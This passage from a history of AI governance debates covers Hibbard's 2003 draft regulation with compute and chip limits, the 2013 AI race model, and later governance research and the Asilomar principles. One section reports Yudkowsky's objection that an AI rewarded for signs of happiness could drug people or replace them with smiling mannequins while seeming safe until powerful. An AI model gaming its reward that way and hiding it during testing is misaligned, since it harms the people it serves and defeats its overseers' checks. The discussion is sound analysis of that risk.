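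He answered the fear that honest projects would obey the rules and lose to dishonest ones. An outlaw project would have to hide its computers and staff, while the American government, with a budget of about $2.3 trillion, could pay for a far larger safe project. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", but hoped that democracies would cooperate more by then, or would develop the technology first because they were richer.

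### Hibbard's draft regulation

Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. On 29 May Hibbard posted a draft, warning that he had no experience of law, politics or security and that professionals would have to refine it.

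The draft applied to any machine that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15, or a million billion. He wanted a number high enough to exclude ordinary heavy computing such as weather prediction, but low enough to include any machine much more intelligent than a human. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more speed could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the programs.

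He expected machine intelligence to appear first in places like the Japanese supercomputer centre he linked to, which had the fastest machine in the world at the time, running at 4 × 10^13 operations per second. His limit was 25 times higher, so the rule would have restricted nobody in 2003. This fits his view that it was too early to regulate.

Every machine above the limit had to start with human happiness as its only "reinforcement value", the thing it is rewarded for and learns to produce more of. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and this program would supply the reward.

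Hibbard offered two ways to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, as only the government may build nuclear weapons. The project could pursue several competing designs, and its large budget would draw talented people away from illegal work. The looser version would also allow licensed private projects with inspectors embedded in their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. Under both versions, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews.

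To catch unlicensed projects, Hibbard proposed regulating chip manufacturers, since chip factories are much less widespread than chips. The government could make manufacturers build a control into every chip faster than N/M operations per second, where M is 1,000 or 10,000. If M is 1,000, the chip limit is 10^12, and it takes 1,000 chips at that limit to reach N. Such a chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the law could forbid open sales of these chips and reserve them for inspected computing centres. Hibbard borrowed the idea of a built-in control from an industry plan he opposed, which would have put copyright protection into chips.

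He also expected police to recruit informers, because an ambitious AI project needs many experts, and experts feud with one another. He proposed international treaties prohibiting the military use of learning machines above the limit. International bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would coordinate the inspections.

### Operations per second and operations in total

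Hibbard's N resembles the compute thresholds in recent laws but measures something different. Those thresholds count all the operations used to train a model, however long training takes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to apply one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump has since revoked the order, which set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. California adopted the same number in a 2025 law, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

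A machine running at Hibbard's limit would take about 3,200 years (10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds) to reach 10^26 operations, and about 320 years to reach the European threshold. A modern data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, could in principle pass 10^26 in under twelve days.

Hibbard's limit applied to a machine's capacity, regardless of how its owner used it. An inspector could check that capacity from the hardware before any training began. But a developer could stay just below the limit and train for longer, which a count of total operations would detect. A limit on total training operations, however, does not restrict how much computing power the finished system uses when it runs. *Keep the Future Human*, a recent argument against building superintelligence, proposes global limits on both training and inference (running a trained model), which comes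 closer to addressing Hibbard's concern.

His limits also became outdated. A single leading AI chip of the early 2020s performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision used for training, which is about his limit for a whole machine. Many phones exceed 10^12, the higher of his two chip limits, which he had thought would be plenty for home users. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, so one meant to govern AI for decades needs a procedure for changing it, and his draft had none.

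The consequences of crossing the threshold differ even more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends training compute as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators should examine, because outsiders can verify it and measure it early. It also grants that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Under the European rules, as the EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds* describes them, a developer above the threshold must evaluate risks, test the model against attack and report serious incidents. Hibbard's draft went much further by prescribing the goals developers had to give their AI.

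### What Hibbard anticipated and what failed

The plan to control chips has held up best. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar case at length. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas AI hardware is tangible and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain. Hibbard had already concluded in 2003 that these features of the hardware might make controls on chips practical.

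Hibbard also saw how a threshold could fail. His message listed several "wild cards". In one, Novamente reached human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit. In another, he imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The chip rule would not apply to the consoles because each was far too slow. Hibbard had no solution except to say that any strategy would have to adapt.

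Legislators faced the same difficulty two decades later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts that an early version of California's bill SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above its threshold. That clause was removed under political pressure. Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, warning that smaller, specialised models it did not cover might be just as dangerous.

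The happiness requirement was the unworkable part. Yudkowsky objected, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply of 30 May, that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could earn its reward by giving people a drug that makes them euphoric, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work until it became powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins, so earlier tests would not reveal the problem.

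Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn that happiness comes from family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never made him want to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But the objection was about what the machine would be rewarded for, not what it would know. A machine could understand human happiness perfectly and still get its reward more easily from a mannequin's smile. Hibbard also cared about his wife for more than the sound of her voice, whereas his draft gave the machine no other value to start with.

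Hibbard withdrew the idea nine years later, for a slightly different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he conceded that an AI rewarded for human satisfaction would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the objection about tiny smiling faces was mistaken, but said his admission had made it moot.

The draft therefore met only part of Yudkowsky's challenge. It was specific, and a government could have enforced the hardware limits. Its central requirement might have done harm by making every large project in the country use the same faulty goal. Yudkowsky had predicted this when he argued against legislating a design. But the licensing system and the chip controls did not depend on that goal, so a government could have used them to slow AI down while researchers looked for a better one.

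Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that "Democracy has known bugs", and he counted Hibbard's proposal as a demonstration of one. He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. But one scientist's first draft on a mailing list is weak evidence about what a legislature would pass after hearing from critics. Yudkowsky had found the flaw within a day, and expert testimony is meant to catch such mistakes, though it would help only if legislators listened to the right expert.

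Hibbard kept asking how SIAI could do without government. In 2006 he sent the organisers of a meeting at Stanford *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether SIAI intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce a friendly design except through government. The local strategy in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is fairly close to the plan Hibbard suspected.

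### Grants, review boards and doubts about control

In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, agreed with SIAI that a ban would fail. He argued that a nuclear bomb needs substantial infrastructure while AI research "can be done in a garage", so no treaty on AI could be verified. But he criticised SIAI's hands-off attitude to government and wanted the United States to pay for research on Friendly AI.

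He thought officials knew too little to write requirements for a Friendly AI, or even to define one well enough to offer a prize. He proposed grants like those the National Institutes of Health gives for medical research. The program would start with a small budget, and panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. This was a publicly funded version of Yudkowsky's selective support, and it carried the same risk of speeding up AI in general.

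In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) mainly called for a new engineering discipline that would build AI with human-friendly values and prove that it kept them. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, they also proposed review boards for research that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's. These boards would resemble the university committees that review medical and social research. A board of specialists could judge projects case by case, so Congress would not need to write a theory of Friendliness into law. It would still need a way to deal with private companies and foreign laboratories that declined to submit their work.

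Goertzel had meanwhile become more doubtful about governments. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) considered a ban before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and policymakers that human-level AI was near. They argued that before such a moment, people would not give up the ordinary AI in search engines, trading systems and military planning, and nobody could say where ordinary AI ended and AGI began. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried and failed to devise tests for telling them apart. Goertzel and Pitt argued that after such a moment, the benefits would be too obvious for every country to stop, technology would advance faster than diplomacy, and cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. They allowed one exception, in which progress stalled after the breakthrough and negotiators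 had time to catch up.

The difficulty Goertzel and Pitt raised over definitions is real, but Hibbard's draft had already suggested a way round it. A regulator could count operations instead of deciding whether a program is generally intelligent, though the count would include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Goertzel and Pitt were also arguing mostly against bans, and their reasons are weaker against licensing or inspection. They had a stake in the debate, since they were developing an open-source AGI themselves and recommended building advanced AGI sooner.

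### Proposals without a community

By 2012, people had proposed a licensing system, research grants and review boards as policies on AI risk, but no community supported any of them. Hibbard reported in May 2003 that SIAI and most members of its mailing list favoured allowing AI without regulation. The proposals also conflicted. McGinnis offered grants as an alternative to regulation, and Yudkowsky said that he was not given to passing regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit the design that Hibbard wanted to make compulsory.

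In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard again called for a broad political movement, this time to stop intelligent machines from reversing the trend towards social equality. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of SIAI, that he considered the political problem harder than the technical one. He hoped a movement could grow out of existing worries about privacy and automation. He said he had written letters to the *New York Times* but had "not been very effective in reaching the broader culture".

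Muehlhauser agreed that the political problem was very hard but doubted that the public could make wise decisions about it. He suggested getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but noted that this might start an arms race. He put more hope in persuading a few leading researchers to delay their work. Hibbard wanted SIAI to take up the political risks as well as the technical ones. *Three new papers on AI risk* records that SIAI listed him among its research associates that year for two papers on the design of safe AI.

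## Governance as a subject of research

When SIAI asked in 2010 for studies of how countries might cooperate on AI, it could already cite one. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) addressed the old dispute over whether competition between countries would defeat any attempt to slow AI down. Some who thought it would had pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined that comparison and discussed how AI differs.

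This was governance research, and so was much of what AI risk advocates wrote about governments over the next decade.

### AI compared with nuclear weapons

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the theme in a long abstract about a possible "intelligence explosion", the process of AI improving AI that could drive a hard takeoff. They worried about the pace of invention after such an explosion. A rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind, and the leader could then perhaps disarm it safely. Gaps of that length are normal. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. By contrast, Shulman and Armstrong did not expect robot weapons to upset the balance of power, because a country that fell slightly behind in drones could still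 deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

The other difference concerned accidents during development. Some scientists on the wartime bomb project wondered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They did informal calculations and judged it extremely improbable, but the more formal analysis came after the tests, too late to prevent a disaster. Shulman and Armstrong inferred that history offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a larger risk of this kind. They feared that in an AI race, the powers most optimistic or careless about the danger would tend to take the lead.

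They concluded that states have more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to reach. Like McGinnis, they thought AI research would be far harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, because inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout each country. The threat of punishment would also be weaker, because a country that cheated successfully might become too strong for anyone to punish. Still, they thought that an agreement could be very beneficial if it averted a race, and that early AI systems might later help enforce safety rules.

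Large data centres have since made inspection look more practical. The argument about incentives has held up better, but it makes warning governments risky. A defence minister who learns that the first country to build advanced AI might disarm all its rivals could decide to build it faster. The abstract also left out companies, and the first reader to comment on it asked whether a corporate arms race deserved attention too.

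By 2025 mainstream security institutions were studying the subject. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers how competition between the United States and China over AGI might affect stability and whether AGI would change the nuclear balance.

### How the race model works

Two years after Shulman and Armstrong promised a mathematical model of an AI race, the Future of Humanity Institute published one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It replaced the states with "teams", which could be governments, companies or laboratories.

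Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins the race to build the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

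Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters. When *µ* is small, the teams are close in ability and skimping on safety is the main way to get ahead.

In the model, teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. They choose the same safety level, *s*, so each has a one in two chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, which is *ε* here. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth nothing, so the team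 gains *εs*. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is also one half. The general formula for *n* teams is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team with capability *x* chooses safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *x*/2 in this example. The more capable team wins. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so the winner's average safety level is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is two in three.

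When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the two leading teams matters. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win by going just below 0.2. It would take that nearly 20% chance of success because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can discourage this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, because the rival would then have to abandon safety altogether to catch up. In general the leader's safety level is the gap divided by *e*, or 1 if that is smaller. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again two in three.

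The formulas give the following chances of disaster for this example and four variations on it.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

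The race is safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other and when the technology rewards skill more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, with enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (*µ*) at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

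Surprisingly, in the model built by Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, and teams that know one another's abilities may be in more danger than teams that know only their own. The paper therefore mentions keeping private knowledge secret as a possible response where skill or enmity is high, but adds that secrecy can get in the way of the trust any agreement would need. It also suggests building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging teams and agreeing to take more precautions than the equilibrium would produce. It does not assign any of these measures to a particular government.

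The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The zeros in the table appear only because the model assumes a team can make its AI completely safe through a known sacrifice, and nobody knows how to do that with advanced AI. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it is creating. Shulman and Armstrong had worried in 2011 about competitors who underestimate the danger. Better relations between rivals would not help much with this, because a team that thinks its AI is harmless will skimp on precautions anyway.

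### A result that later research changed

Basing policy on the 2013 model would have been risky, because its finding about information depended on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by AI governance researchers, varied this assumption. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead brings a large advantage in the chance of winning. When teams learn about their rivals' capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close may cut corners to get ahead. The paper found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, everyone is better off if capabilities are public.

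Anyone who had asked governments in 2013 to keep AI projects' progress secret would therefore have been asking for something that does harm in many of the races the later model covers. In the discussion below *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the 2012 list of strategic questions, a commenter associated with the Future of Humanity Institute suggested the opposite approach of rewarding companies that published interim results, to reduce the risk of an arms race. Whether secrecy or openness would help depends on how decisive the real race is, which neither model can measure. The choice also matters for treaties, because inspections give each side information about the other.

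*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) brought states back into the mathematical models. It describes two states competing to deploy a technology dangerous to both, and examines how their willingness to cut corners depends on their relative knowledge, their enmity and how much performance they must give up for safety.

### What Bostrom recommended doing first

Bostrom restated the race model in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience. Near the end, he asked what people should do first, given how little anyone understood. He favored problems that were urgent and important, where extra effort would make a noticeable difference, and whose solution would be good across a wide range of possible futures. He meant the last condition to keep well-intentioned people from making things worse.

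He proposed two priorities, strategic analysis and capacity building. Strategic analysis meant looking for "crucial considerations", arguments that could change which goals are worth pursuing, not just how to pursue them. By capacity he meant mainly people and institutions, specifically donors and researchers who took the distant future seriously and could change course in response to the analysis. He also recommended technical work on AI safety and better practices among AI developers. Elsewhere in the book he argued that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, a principle that companies as well as governments could adopt.

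His conditions help explain why no law headed the list. A strict American law might protect everyone or hand the lead to a less careful country, so it would not be good across a wide range of futures. Training more people to study the question looks safer, though, like selective support, it can backfire by attracting people who would rather build AI.

The book itself considerably advanced the second priority. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on catastrophic risks from AI, describes the attention the book received, together with rapid progress in machine learning, as a rallying cry for talent and funding.

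### Criteria for policies that nobody had written yet

Two years later, in 2016, Bostrom and two colleagues at the institute, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, wrote the first version of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper on what a good policy for superintelligence would look like. They asked how superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities were to begin with. They did not want to argue for one political outlook, since readers would disagree about that. They compared their approach to a vector field, a mathematical map with an arrow at every point. A socialist and a libertarian start at different points, but their arrows may point in a similar direction.

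One of their examples is a basic income. They calculate that giving everyone alive $40,000 a year for 5% of the world's output would require an economy roughly 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. If superintelligence produced such growth, the income would be more generous than any government could afford now and take a smaller share of output. Both mild opponents and mild supporters of a basic income today therefore have reason to view it more favourably.

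Reasoning of this kind gave them twelve "desiderata", or desirable features, under four headings.

| Heading | Desirable features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fairly fast progress towards safe superintelligence; working safety techniques and a cautious approach; the ability to take drastic stabilising measures if a catastrophe would otherwise follow; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; a small share of resources for any widely acceptable value that is cheap to satisfy; continuity in the distribution of wealth and power |
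| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds capable of feeling; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding among those in charge; the ability to decide quickly; rules that can adapt |

The argument for sharing the benefits of superintelligence is that everyone would bear part of the risk if someone built it, so fairness requires that everyone also receive part of the gains. This includes people who have never heard of AI, such as a girl in a village in Azerbaijan.

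The list helps readers find what a proposal has overlooked, but the paper gives no weights to the twelve features, so two people could agree on all of them and still prefer different proposals. A worldwide licence for training large AI systems, for example, would probably do well on caution and badly on fast progress. It might help governments stabilise a crisis, or it might concentrate power in whichever body issued the licences. The paper also counts intensive global surveillance among its "drastic" measures, and many people would consider that catastrophic in itself.

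Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to "further research" and noted that each would have to suit a particular actor's resources and political limits. They came closest to a request in a footnote, where they said policymakers should put more effort into existing problems of global coordination, partly to gain practice for larger ones. They didn't name any particular policymakers, and no outsider could check whether anyone had complied.

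### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe went on to direct the Centre for the Governance of AI within the Future of Humanity Institute. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said it had almost a dozen people. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) laid out what they and others might study. It distinguished AI safety, which concerns how people build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it.

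Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory realises, in a year's time, that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion, hacking or strategy within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory would not know which abilities would come first or how to build them safely. Governments would have to decide what to do before anyone had worked out the answers. Dafoe saw AI governance largely as preparation for such a situation.

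The agenda has three parts, which he compared to parts of planning a city. Work on the technical landscape, which includes forecasting what AI will be able to do, is like finding out the strength and price of steel. Work on AI politics is like studying what builders, residents and businesses want and how they might obstruct one another. Work on ideal governance is like drawing the master plan.

Many of Dafoe's political questions concern states. He asked when a government would take control of AI research or make it secret, what might start an international race, and which agreements or institutions could end one. He also asked whether outsiders could tell that an AI system was safe without intrusive inspections, since an agreement might depend on that. Finally, he asked how much it matters whether the leader in a race has a large lead, or is based in China or the United States.

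Dafoe deliberately gave no strong advice about which research to do first, because he thought a vast range of work was needed and people should follow their own strengths and interests. He suggested choosing questions that were important, tractable and neglected, but his simplest advice was to start with whatever ideas "most grab you". This was still some way from telling governments what to do. Dafoe had told an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017 that designing and enacting effective global policy would take much more work, and Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, described the field as still "in its infancy". In February 2018, some of his Oxford colleagues had gone further by offering advice to policymakers in a report on malicious uses of AI.

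### The argument for research before demands

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI to work for the funder, gave the clearest statement of why advocates should hold back. He was interested in "transformative AI", meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wanted to support "intermediate goals", such as a particular law, that would make a good outcome more likely, but he did not know which goals would do so.

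Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for the problem of not knowing whether a change would be good or bad overall. His first example was regulation. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might increase it by shifting AI development to states with lower safety standards. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had been confident in 2001 that regulation would be harmful. Muehlhauser's other example was faster progress in AI, which might make politics more cooperative through economic growth but would leave less time to prepare.

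He illustrated its effect with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. The second has the same chance of benefit but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 each. A donor can accept many grants that achieve nothing, but a modest chance of harm quickly makes a grant poor value for money.

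The same numbers illustrate the possible value of research. If researchers could find out in advance whether the second grant would do harm, the donor would cancel it in those cases, raising its expected value from 20 units to 40. But if there is only a 50% chance that the donor can still act once the research is finished, the expected value falls back to 20 units and waiting gains nothing. The argument for research first is therefore strong when researchers are likely to find the answer while legislators are still likely to be listening, but weak when the question has no discoverable answer or governments are about to make decisions that they will find hard to undo.

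Waiting could also turn out well or badly, because companies and armies go on building AI if governments do nothing. Research can do harm too. Dafoe's agenda cites work on the damage that may follow from describing AI development as a race, a description researchers had by then been using for almost a decade.

Open Philanthropy funded more than research. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that were meant at least partly to affect AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. Some paid for advice to governments, including grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy also supported advocacy for a few goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods of ensuring that advanced AI systems are reliable. But it had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations about their effects kept changing.

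Muehlhauser repeated the point the following year in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, where he listed the lack of "strategic clarity" as one of the bottlenecks that kept him from giving money away faster. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, similarly says in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious ways to improve outcomes when it began working in the field.

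### The list of 2023

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. He recalled his earlier doubts and listed measures he now thought would probably help. Four concerned hardware: security features in the most advanced chips, a system for tracking those chips, licences for large clusters of them, and a way to shut such clusters down quickly. He also wanted licences for the most capable models, export controls on them, and requirements to test them, protect them from theft and report certain accidents. The rest were clearer liability for developers, public money for research on safety and computer security, and a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate on safety.

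Many of these ideas were specific enough that outsiders could have checked whether Congress had adopted them, though all still needed detailed drafting. They were one person's tentative ideas and not yet a demand, but they show that the uncertainty of 2020 was not permanent.

It is less clear how much governance research contributed to the demands on governments. Neither the race model nor the twelve desiderata implies that Congress should license clusters of chips. In 2003, after a few weeks of argument on a mailing list, Hibbard had already proposed licensing powerful computers and building controls into chips. But Hibbard was guessing about what advanced AI would require. By 2023 it was clear how much the leading systems depended on specialised chips, and researchers had studied how governments might use that fact. The proposal had become sensible largely because of how the technology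 developed, but somebody still had to notice that it made such controls possible.

### Whether the research was too abstract to use

Some people who lobby the US Congress on AI object that most governance research is too far removed from policy decisions to affect them. A paper on the general features of good policy can help only if someone turns it into a specific proposal, legislators are persuaded to take it up, and they pass it. Even if each of those steps had a one in three chance, the paper would have less than a 4% chance of contributing to a law. Better papers would hardly improve those odds if nobody was writing bills or visiting legislators.

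The works from 2009 to 2018 described above give the objection plenty of support. None of them contains an attempt to meet Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge to name one enforceable regulation. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that leaders of governments and firms were asking for guidance, but he responded with a list of questions for scholars rather than definite proposals.

Defenders of the early research can answer that it should be judged by what it made possible. People trained in it later wrote about practical measures. Researchers from the centre Dafoe directed were among those who argued in 2024 for governing AI through computing power, a far more concrete subject than the desiderata. The revised finding on information also suggests that abstract work can stop advocates from asking for the wrong thing, even if legislators don't read it.

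Muehlhauser's own example of research that led to a law is the best evidence for this reply. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to the more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Ash Carter, one of its authors, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed behind to draft a bill with their staff. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

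Muehlhauser used the case only to show that governing a technology can have very large effects, and did not suggest that AI poses a similar risk. The case also differs from the AI research of the 2010s in ways that support the objectors. Carter's group studied weapons that already existed, during a crisis that every senator could see. The senators' staff were working on a similar plan before Carter arrived, and he helped to write the law. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn left it to later researchers to decide which officials to approach and what to ask for.

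## The Asilomar AI Principles as a policy document

In early January 2015, about six months after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute brought AI risk advocates together with people building AI at a meeting in Puerto Rico. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Hibbard attended, as did the three founders of DeepMind and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The organisers kept journalists out so everyone could speak candidly.

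On the last morning, speakers discussed how legislation could protect both consumers and the AI industry, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). If self-driving cars halved road deaths, for example, their makers might still face thousands of lawsuits over the remaining deaths. The programme's questions for the previous afternoon's session on superintelligence covered likely outcomes, containment and whether Friendly AI was feasible, but not law.

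The Future of Life Institute also published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want, but asked nothing of any government. Over 70 scientists and AI safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Yudkowsky and Hibbard, who had argued about regulation in 2003 but could both support more research on safe AI.

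In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the longer document that came with the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) treated law and policy as subjects for study. They asked whether anyone could define "autonomy" precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such a ban would be enforceable. They mentioned a law professor's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission without endorsing it. They also suggested criteria for judging a policy, such as whether anyone can verify compliance, how much it reduces risk, and whether it can adapt to changing circumstances.

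All of this appears under short-term research. The long-term priorities, which concern AI that surpasses humans at most mental tasks, are nearly all technical and include almost no legal work. Examples are proving that a program will stay safe while it rewrites itself and designing one that will not resist being shut down.

### How the Institute drew up the principles

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. The organisers first read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They merged the overlapping views into draft principles, surveyed the attendees before the conference, and revised the draft heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed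 the new version, adding some principles, improving others and sometimes producing competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

The 90% threshold was a high bar for each principle, but it is weaker evidence of support for the whole list. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150, so up to 15 of them could have rejected any given principle. With 23 principles, every participant could have rejected at least two. The threshold also favoured general wording, because hardly anyone opposes safety, but a proposal to license AI developers would have lost the support of everyone who disliked licences.

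*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), which includes the schedule and a list of names, shows that most participants came from universities and AI companies. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Shulman and Dafoe attended, as did senior people from Google, Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI. Governments had few representatives. The policy panel had seven members. One worked for IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and another for a United Nations institute on crime and justice. A third, the astronomer Martin Rees, sat in Britain's House of Lords but attended as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The others came from universities and campaigning organisations.

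The organisers had modest hopes for the principles. They wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that the principles should provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". According to the text of a California resolution published by CalMatters, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed by 2023. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Stuart Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

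### Whom the principles address

The table groups all 23 principles by who is supposed to follow them and keeps the Future of Life Institute's numbering. The full text is in the Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Addressee | Principles |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Aim to create beneficial intelligence (1) |
| Researchers and developers | Build a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency (4) |
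| Developers | Cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (5); accept responsibility for the moral implications of advanced AI (9); align the goals of highly autonomous systems with human values (10); make AI compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity (11) |
| Researchers and policymakers | Have a constructive exchange (3) |
| Nobody named, but states would have to do most of the work | Explanations for court decisions that involve AI (8); people's control over their own data (12); no unreasonable loss of liberty when AI processes personal data (13); wide sharing of prosperity (15); no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (18) |
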